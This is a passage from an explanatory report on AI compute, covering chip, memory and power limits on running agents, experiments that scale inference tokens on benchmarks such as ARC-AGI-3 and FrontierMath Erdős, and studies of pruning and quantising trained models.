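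The difference came mainly from Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of agent capacity but only half of peak arithmetic. According to the index, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s from the previous generation. It has more memory and bandwidth, exchanges data with neighbouring chips faster, and supports number formats with fewer bits. Measuring only the chips' arithmetic therefore understates how quickly the number of agents they could run has grown.

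This growth is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. When sales grow more slowly than the total stock, the stock's growth rate falls towards that of sales. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain from NVIDIA's next design, with each VR200 worth about 2.2 GB300s. The index measures potential performance, and in a test with Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The same shortfall every year would halve the number of agents but leave the growth rate unchanged.

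Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the tenfold growth in tokens, so the November figures weaken the forecast of a crunch but do not refute it.

### Memory, chips and electricity at the end of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would become about 50 million by January 2027, somewhat more than the 40 million that Dean forecast for the end of 2026. Part of this growth comes from Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

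An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to connect them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced processor supply. Chipmakers could therefore switch processor production from phones and other products to AI, but there was almost no memory or packaging left to divert. In April 2025, Dean had predicted that memory and packaging would limit growth in the number of chips to about 1.65-fold a year, and that processor production would become the tighter limit only after 2027.

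High-bandwidth memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The increase could reflect a memory shortage, but newer chips also carry more memory. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Patel says he expects a severe memory shortage. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits.

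The bandwidth of the memory shipped with AI chips is growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, faster than the chips' arithmetic capacity. Memory can still be in shortage while supply grows, if buyers want even more. The leading developers can also run more copies of frontier models without any new chips being made, by outbidding other users for chips if their agents earn more per chip than other uses do. Epoch AI finds that these developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled.

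Electricity is a smaller constraint at the global level. According to The Decoder, the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City but only 0.3% of average world electricity use. Dean projected about 60 GW by the end of 2027, including 50 GW in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Patel does not expect power to hold back American data centres.

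Even a small share of a country's electricity can be hard to deliver to one place. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose capacity Epoch AI put at about 946 MW in September 2026. That is the output of a large power station. A site this size needs either a grid connection of that capacity or its own generators, and a delay in getting them leaves chips idle even if the country has power to spare. Few sites are comparable. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

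Money may run short before power does. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, construction comes to $7.6 billion a year, more than eight times the operating cost, so even doubling electricity prices would add little to the cost of running a copy. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. In a case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

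### Energy per request and per agent

Energy use varies widely between AI queries, so the single per-query figure that developers often give is not very informative. Epoch AI estimates that a request to Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of output takes about 0.06 watt-hours of chip energy, while one with a 128,000-token prompt and the same output takes about 2.4 watt-hours. An agent that made 100 of the longer requests for one task, and processed the whole prompt again each time, would use 240 watt-hours, about 4,000 times as much as the single short request. An average from a chat service, where most requests are short, is therefore of little use for estimating how much energy agents will need.

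These figures leave out cooling and other equipment in the building, machines kept ready for busy hours, and the energy used for training. The share of training energy assigned to each request depends on how many people use the model before it is replaced.

Power per agent is more useful for working out how many agents a site can run. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, measures it directly by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents. Its test finds how many agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt of measured power, while meeting targets for speed and response time. Because the sessions are real, the test accounts for cache reuse, which Epoch AI's May calculation left out.

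The 72 chips in the rack with 800 agents draw about 86 kW, or 108 watts per agent, while each agent writes 35 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens in its cache. By this rough estimate, a site like Colossus 2 could run nearly 6 million of these agents if two thirds of its power reached such chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, each copy would need about 8 watts, even if the model processed every prompt from scratch.

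### Which limit binds now

In 2024 Epoch AI forecast how large a single training run could become by 2030, given limits on power, chip production, training data, and the delays in moving data within and between chips. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible, and that power would be the first of the four to limit them. At the end of 2026, chip production, particularly memory and packaging, is a tighter constraint than power.

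The two findings are compatible because power use is growing so quickly. If it doubled every year from Dean's 62 GW at the end of 2027, it would reach about 250 GW two years later. If four fifths of that were in the United States, as Dean assumes for 2027, AI data centres would need about 15% of American generating capacity. Power could then replace memory as the main constraint, as Epoch AI forecast in 2024, unless a shortage of chips had slowed the growth first. That forecast was also about training, where a run may need a lot of power at a few connected sites, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run at any site with a rack and a connection.

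Of the three meanings of "bottleneck", these figures best support a limit on the number of copies that can run at once. They do not show that a very capable system is physically impossible, since they are all estimates of how many copies would fit on the chips if the system existed. They give some support to a limit of cost, because scarce memory raises prices and the heaviest users already spend hundreds of dollars a day. But the limit on copies is high. Even the pessimistic figure of 14 million is far more than the number of AI researchers, although it applies to a model somewhat behind the frontier.

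How much a smaller model would raise the limit depends on the work. In the rack with 800 long-running agents, caches account for almost 90% of the memory traffic. Storing the parameters in half as many bits would make room for only about 55 more agents at the same speed, whereas halving the caches would double the number to 1,600. For short requests in large batches, arithmetic sets the limit, so a model with fewer active parameters could serve more users. Compressing the parameters helps most when few users share them or when the model has to fit on a single small device.

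## Experiments that give the same model more computation per answer

The number of jobs that the world's chips can do depends partly on how many tokens each job takes. Researchers measure how much answers improve with extra tokens by keeping the model fixed and changing only how much computation it may use on each question.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and longer runs

The simplest way to use more computation per answer is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Developers usually offer this as an effort setting, with labels such as "low", "high" and "max". In a longer chain of reasoning, the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, but the user pays for every token.

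An operator can also have the model attempt a question several times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Real gains are often smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test of 48 very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, the two runs should have solved about 11. The gain also depends on recognising the correct attempt. A program can do this for a formal proof or for code that comes with tests, but not for most business plans.

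An agent, meaning a model that uses tools, can also work for longer. It can run a program, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. Long runs produce more text than the model can take in at once, so it periodically replaces the older text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

### Why each equal gain costs ten times as much

When researchers plot the score against the logarithm of the computation used, they often get a roughly straight line. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), found that on several reasoning tests, 100 times as much computation per answer takes a model from about 20% to about 80%. That is 30 percentage points for each factor of ten. If a score of 20% costs $1 per question, then

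score = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(cost in dollars)

| Cost per question | Score | Cost of the last percentage point | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $0.07 | $5 |
| $10 | 50% | $0.74 | $20 |
| $100 | 80% | $7.39 | $125 |

The first 30 points cost an extra $9 per question, and the next 30 cost an extra $90. The line has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and Ord notes that some models level off below 80%.

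A straight line of this kind appears when the questions differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in 10 on one group of questions, one time in 100 on a second, and one time in 1,000 on a third. Ten attempts per question solve about two thirds of the easiest group and a tenth of the middle one. A hundred attempts solve nearly all of the easiest group and about two thirds of the middle one. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds roughly one more group's worth of solved questions.

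In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computation.

### Larger token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has run some of the broadest experiments. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, which is 10 to 1,000 times what such tests usually allow. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of those attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results on hacking tasks with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

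Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many academic fields) and TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line). The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its curve is rough. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of about 16,000 tokens, although the experiment allowed 600 times as many. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

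The best way to spend the tokens also differed by task. Separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks in which the model changes files or programs step by step. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The results with feedback overstate how well the model would do on some real work, where nobody knows the right answer and so cannot tell the model that its answer is wrong.

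AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent rereads its earlier text at every step. This is presumably why 50 million tokens can cost so little.

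AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, including the money spent on failed attempts. This cost is very high with a tiny token budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Successes are cheapest with a budget near the point where the cost stops falling, even though a larger budget would still raise the score.

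### Effort settings and cost on ARC-AGI-3

More thinking does not always raise the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of the whole test at six effort settings. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

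| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

As effort rose from low to max, the score in the standard harness more than tripled and the cost fell by almost a third. A game takes many moves, and the model must reread its notes before each one. It probably needs fewer moves if it thinks harder about each. The logarithmic rule concerns total computation, which the effort setting predicts poorly in a task with many steps.

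The choice of harness affected the results more than the effort setting did. At max effort, the provider adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer output tokens because it retained what it had learned about each game.

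A cost curve therefore describes a model together with its software and settings, many of which the developer designs. OpenAI chose the label "max", which does not refer to a fixed amount of computation, so another company's "max" may differ. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, saw a potential parity problem when companies use different settings. He accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers if the company clearly reports them and the cost.

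### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

People can solve all the ARC games, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed most of them, and Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

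GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. At $300 per attempt, a run of all 68 costs about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solved problem.

A pricing mistake gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget of $300 per attempt, and with that larger budget it would have scored three instead of two. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted only solutions that had cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405.

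They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of over $220,000:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | – |

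Spending about 11 times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five. This fits the pattern of diminishing returns, but it is not a measured curve, because the setups varied and some of the money was spent solving the same problems again. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failed attempts. An operator who had known in advance which problems Astra could solve would have saved nearly all of that money.

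These attempts don't show whether Astra's chance of solving the 56 problems it never solved is very small or zero. More attempts would eventually work if the chance is one in 1,000, but no number of attempts would be enough if it is zero. A better model may still succeed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

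Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems with an 18-page proof whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it.

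Companies' announcements rarely include enough information for this kind of accounting. OpenAI reported ten mathematical results from Astra in August 2026. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out that the price of about $2,000 left out any failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company had not disclosed how many or what they cost.

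### Ord's argument that users pay the cost every time

Ord thinks this spending will become a lasting burden on AI progress. Developers now follow the main phase of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* (2025), Ord argued that most of the improvement from this training comes from more computation per answer. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he thinks probably came from Sonnet 3.6 through such training. When the two models' answers were the same length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

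This changes who pays and how often, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, while a longer answer costs more every time. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning might add only 1% to the cost of training, but getting the full improvement makes each use 30 times as expensive.

Ord then asks whether more reinforcement learning could replace longer answers. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show that its score on a mathematics competition rose with both reinforcement learning and computation per answer. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord found similar results in the training of o3, whose score rose from about 26% to 88%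 over a 10,000-fold increase. By this estimate, using ten times as much reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer.

This was cheap while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Once it costs as much as the main phase, another tenfold increase makes total training cost 5.5 times as much. By Ord's exchange rate, a developer could get the same gain by making the model's answers 3.2 times as long. More training is then cheaper only if the developer spends at least twice as much on inference as on training. For the next tenfold increase to be cheaper than longer answers, inference would have to cost about 20 times the original training bill. Ord concludes that developers will have to rely mainly on longer answers. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he adds that no form of scaling can continue forever if steady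 gains need exponentially growing inputs.

### Epoch AI's two replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs useful, and that many harder tasks need more steps. It disputes how long the inference cost burden lasts and how poor the returns to reinforcement learning are.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At Epoch's estimated rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two to three years.

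This weakens Ord's argument for anyone who can wait, but less so for someone who needs the newest ability now. It also does not show that the next gain at the frontier will be cheap. Epoch AI says the decline may slow because very small models may never manage difficult agent work. It also says benchmarks may overstate the ability of distilled models.

Epoch AI also objects that Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points in charts that OpenAI published without full details. In another group's experiments, an improved method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in computation as a common older one. Those experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 or o3, but if OpenAI's methods have also become twice as good by this measure, matching a hundredfold increase in tokens would take only a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, rather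 than 10,000-fold.

### Larger tasks and the cost of a person

Longer answers may also mean that models are doing larger jobs. Suppose a model does a job for $10 that a person would do for $100. If its successor does a job for $100 that a person would do for $1,000, the bill has grown tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. If the successor instead does the original job more reliably for $100, it costs as much as the person.

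*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "inference scaling" only when the cost of doing a task with AI rises relative to the cost of a person doing it. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The plots use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they are not evidence for the claim about 2025.

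A reader commenting on Redwood's post suggested comparing how fast the cost of a task doubles with how fast the length of the tasks doubles. If cost grows faster, AI is becoming less competitive with people at the frontier, as Ord fears. AISI has part of the data, for hacking tasks. It measures how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, that time has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models may use more of the allowance, but none can exceed it. The growth therefore did not require ever larger budgets, which supports Redwood's reading.

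Raising the token limit for a given model gives a result closer to Ord's. For frontier models, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated task length from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold and the task length 7-fold, so the number of tokens allowed per hour of human work almost tripled. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task in this set takes 12 hours.

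AISI also compared the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task with the time a person needs. It reports that tokens rise as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, which means that long tasks need no more tokens per hour of human time than short ones. But AISI's own examples imply a steeper rise. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and a week's work at billions. A working week is 2,400 minutes, so tokens rise at least 100,000-fold while human time rises 2,400-fold, which requires a power of at least about 1.5. At a power of 1.5, a task 100 times as long would need ten times as many tokens per hour of human time. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, and Ord has since asked the same question, whether AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

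The current cost matters as well as its growth. At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert would charge $1,200 for a 12-hour hacking task, 20 times the price of AISI's most expensive runs. The model would be cheaper even if only one run in ten succeeded. But on the ARC games, Astra cost many times as much per game as a person. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before small bonuses, so the $17,332 cost of Astra's cheapest run would have paid for about 1,360 attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that.

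Nobody has added up what people have spent on the Erdős problems, so there is no human figure to compare with the model's cost. The first problem on the list dates from 1931. In Zvi's post, the statistician Nate Silver asks what mathematicians would achieve with the same money.

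## Experiments that shrink a trained model by pruning and quantisation

Longer reasoning adds tokens to an answer. Pruning and quantisation shrink a trained model so that each token takes less compute or energy to generate. They can avoid making the model perform worse only if it has more parameters than it needs or stores them more precisely than necessary.

### Why a trained model has room to spare

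Training a model requires more precise numbers than running it, because training changes the parameters in very small steps. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so most of these steps would be too small to change a 4-bit parameter. After training, the parameters stop changing, so much of that precision may be unnecessary.

Training a network also seems to take more parameters than running the trained network. Researchers had long been able to remove over 90% of the parameters from some trained networks without losing accuracy. But networks trained at the reduced size from the start learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that such small networks can learn well if their parameters start at the right values.

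Their experiments used small image-recognition networks. They gave a network random starting values, trained it, and removed the parameters closest to zero. They then reset the rest to their original starting values and trained the smaller network again. They repeated this cycle many times, typically removing about a fifth of the remaining parameters each round. They called the small networks that still learned well "winning tickets".

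One full network, which recognised handwritten digits, had 266,000 parameters. With 21% of them it finished learning 38% sooner, and its performance fell back to the full network's only when 3.6% were left. Three networks that classified small photographs stayed above their original accuracy with just over 2% of their parameters. These results depended on the original starting values. When Frankle and Carbin gave the digit network's surviving connections new random values, accuracy dropped below the original when about 21% of the parameters were left, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets.

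They conjectured that a large network is easier to train because it contains more small networks, so at least one of them is likely to have good starting values. If so, most of the other parameters could be removed after training. They did not test this.

The method doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, since finding the ticket that keeps 3.6% of the weights takes about 15 rounds of training. In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found that it worked at high learning rates only if the rate rose gradually at the start. Their largest network had 20 million parameters, and results from language models a thousand times larger are much less favourable to pruning.

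### Training large and compressing afterwards

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, tested whether a developer who needs a small model should train a large one and shrink it. They used versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, that had 3 to 24 layers and various widths. They trained each version for the same time, about 12 days, and then taught it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then pruned 15% to 90% of each model's parameters, or stored each parameter in 8, 6 or 4 bits.

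For most memory budgets, the most accurate model was a large one, heavily compressed. Rounding also changed the parameters of deeper models less on average. Removing 30–40% of the parameters and storing the rest in 6 to 8 bits each worked particularly well. This makes the model six to nine times smaller than it was at the original 32 bits, and about three to four and a half times smaller than it would be at the 16 bits that are usual now, before counting the space needed to record which parameters remain. Below 4 bits, accuracy fell severely.

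The larger models were not fully trained, which might have made them easier to compress. Li and colleagues checked this by quantising models at different stages of training. The accuracy lost at 4 bits hardly changed with longer training but depended strongly on model size. Still, the experiment used only 3.4 billion words of training data and measured memory but not speed. Li and colleagues' advice to train a very large model briefly is also close to that of Kaplan and colleagues, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected.

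### How quantisation works

The simplest method starts by choosing a scale for a set of parameters. For b bits, the rule is

scale = largest absolute value in the set ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

The computer divides each parameter by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number as a code. To use the parameter again, it multiplies the code by the scale. With four parameters, the largest of them 0.70, the scale is 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.23 at 3 bits:

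| Original | 4-bit code | Restored value | 3-bit code | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The largest error rises from 0.04 to 0.11 when the codes lose one bit.

One unusually large parameter can make the rounding too coarse for the others in the set. If a fifth parameter were 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0, and three of the four original values would become zero. Engineers therefore divide the parameters into small groups, typically of 128, and give each group its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 parameters adds an eighth of a bit to each, so a "4-bit" model uses slightly more than 4 bits per parameter.

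Better methods also correct for rounding errors. GPTQ, which many of the experiments below use, runs sample text through the model and is designed to preserve each layer's output rather than each parameter. After rounding one parameter, it adjusts others to compensate. Suppose the last two parameters in the table always receive the same input. Their combined effect is 0.16, but rounding them separately reduces it to 0.10. Adding the 0.02 lost from the third parameter to the fourth makes the fourth 0.06, which rounds to 0.10. The combined effect is then 0.20, which is closer to 0.16, although the fourth parameter is further from its original value.

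If rounding a trained model's parameters harms its performance too much, the developer can round them during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. This takes more compute, because it requires a new training run or at least some further training.

### Removing single parameters or whole blocks

The simplest way to prune individual parameters is to remove those closest to zero. A method called Wanda instead scores each parameter by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, so it can keep a small parameter that acts on a strong signal. Both methods set the removed parameters to zero.

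Scattered zeros save less space than their number suggests, because the computer has to record where they are. A simple map of their positions takes one bit per parameter. Removing 20% of the parameters from a 16-bit model saves an average of 3.2 bits per parameter, which is more than the map takes up. In a 4-bit model the saving is only 0.8 bits, so the file with its map is larger than the original. Ordinary chips also gain little speed from scattered zeros, because they process whole tables at once. Some chips can run faster when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, but this pattern requires removing half the parameters and leaves less choice about which ones.

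Pruning can also remove whole layers, attention heads, or rows and columns of a table. This leaves an ordinary, smaller model that runs faster on any chip. Removing 8 of 32 equal layers cuts the layers' total parameters, arithmetic and key-value cache by a quarter. But removing a whole layer discards useful parameters along with dispensable ones, so developers usually have to retrain the model afterwards, often on the outputs of the original.

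### Savings on actual chips

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, timed several Qwen3 models on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip:

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 15.5 GB | 9.9 ms | 110 |
| 8 billion | 8 | 7.8 GB | 5.8 ms | 201 |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4.0 GB | 3.8 ms | 339 |
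| 32 billion | 4 | 15.5 GB | 8.7 ms | 150 |

Quantising from 16 to 4 bits cut memory use 3.8-fold and the time per token 2.6-fold. The 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits used the same amount of memory as the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and was slightly faster. Ayadi and colleagues did not measure energy, but if the chip drew the same power throughout, energy per token also fell about 2.6-fold.

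Rounding only the parameters may save less on a busy service. It reduces the data that the chip has to fetch, but the chip still converts the codes back and calculates with more precise numbers. When many users share a model and arithmetic limits its speed, the operator also has to round the intermediate results that pass between layers, and use a chip that can calculate with them directly, to speed it up. Even then, halving the number of bits usually makes a system less than twice as fast, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). The operator also has to compress the caches separately, which matters most for long-running agents.

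### The scaling-down laws

In the broadest recent comparison, *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve public models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and measured how much the models' loss rose on mathematics, code, and questions that require combining several facts. To vary size and training separately, they also used Pythia, a family of older models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They used three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, at three stages of training each.

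Here the loss covers only the tokens of correct answers. An increase of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of these tokens by about 10%, and an increase of 1 lowers it by 63%. Cheng and colleagues used 64 problems of each kind.

In the Pythia models, losses climbed steeply once fewer than about 80% of the parameters were left. Quantisation had a sharp threshold, with large losses at 3 bits and small ones from 4 bits up. The public models varied much more, as these increases in loss for six of them show:

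| Model | 30% pruned: maths | Code | Questions | 4 bits: maths | Code | Questions | 3 bits: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.49 | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 8.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 10.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 | 4.69 | 3.59 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.67 | 18.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 2.89 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 20.35 |
| Muse 30B | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.58 | 2.06 | −0.11 | 11.14 |
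| OLMo 3 32B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

At 8 and 6 bits, every model stayed within 0.01 of its original loss. At 4 bits, Cheng and colleagues describe the damage as one to two for small models and a few tenths for large ones, but their figures for Muse 30B and Gemma 4 31B do not fit that description. Size does not guarantee that a model can withstand pruning either. With 30% of the parameters removed, Gemma 3 27B lost about six times as much on mathematics as the 12-billion-parameter version, while OLMo 3 32B lost at most 0.63 on any of the three abilities even with 70% removed. Something in how developers train a model family evidently matters a great deal, but Cheng and colleagues did not identify it.

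The abilities that pruning harms most and least also vary between models. In most Qwen3 models, pruning harmed question answering least and often lowered the loss on it, while in Gemma 4 31B it harmed question answering most. A developer who tests a compressed model only on mathematics therefore can't assume that its other abilities have survived equally well.

For mathematics and code, the damage from pruning followed a common curve:

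added loss = A × (share removed ÷ 0.3)^γ

The exponent γ was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. Doubling the share of parameters removed therefore multiplies the damage to mathematics by about 13. This explains why light pruning looks harmless and slightly heavier pruning can ruin a model. The damage at 30%, A, depends on the model's size, training data and original loss.

The shape of the curve also held for the OLMo 2 models and for pruning with Wanda. With half the usual number of test measurements, the curve predicted the damage to mathematics and code almost as well as a more complicated formula that used all of them. But its constants have to be refitted in each setting. The constants fitted to Pythia gave errors of 0.4 to 1.9 on OLMo 2. The curve also predicted poorly outside the range of pruning that Cheng and colleagues used to fit it.

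These experiments probably overstate the damage that a careful engineer would do. The large comparison used the simplest pruning rule, and its quantisation used one scale per table row and did not correct for rounding errors. In Gemma 3 4B, removing half the parameters by the simple rule raised the mathematics loss by 7.0, while Wanda raised it by 0.48. Wanda leaves some tables untouched, however, so the same percentage removes fewer parameters in total. In the Pythia tests, using smaller quantisation groups also reduced the damage at 3 bits.

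Loss is also an imperfect measure of success. As loss rose, accuracy fell along roughly the same curve across seven pruned models. But when pruning lowered OLMo 3 32B's loss on questions, the model did not answer more of them correctly, so the negative numbers in the table are not evidence that compression improved the models.

Cheng and colleagues also compared methods at equal storage on four models. On mathematics and code, no other method beat the best quantised version by more than 0.047. Quantisation is therefore the natural first choice when memory is limited, especially as it also speeds up the model on ordinary chips.

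### Four bits as the best compromise

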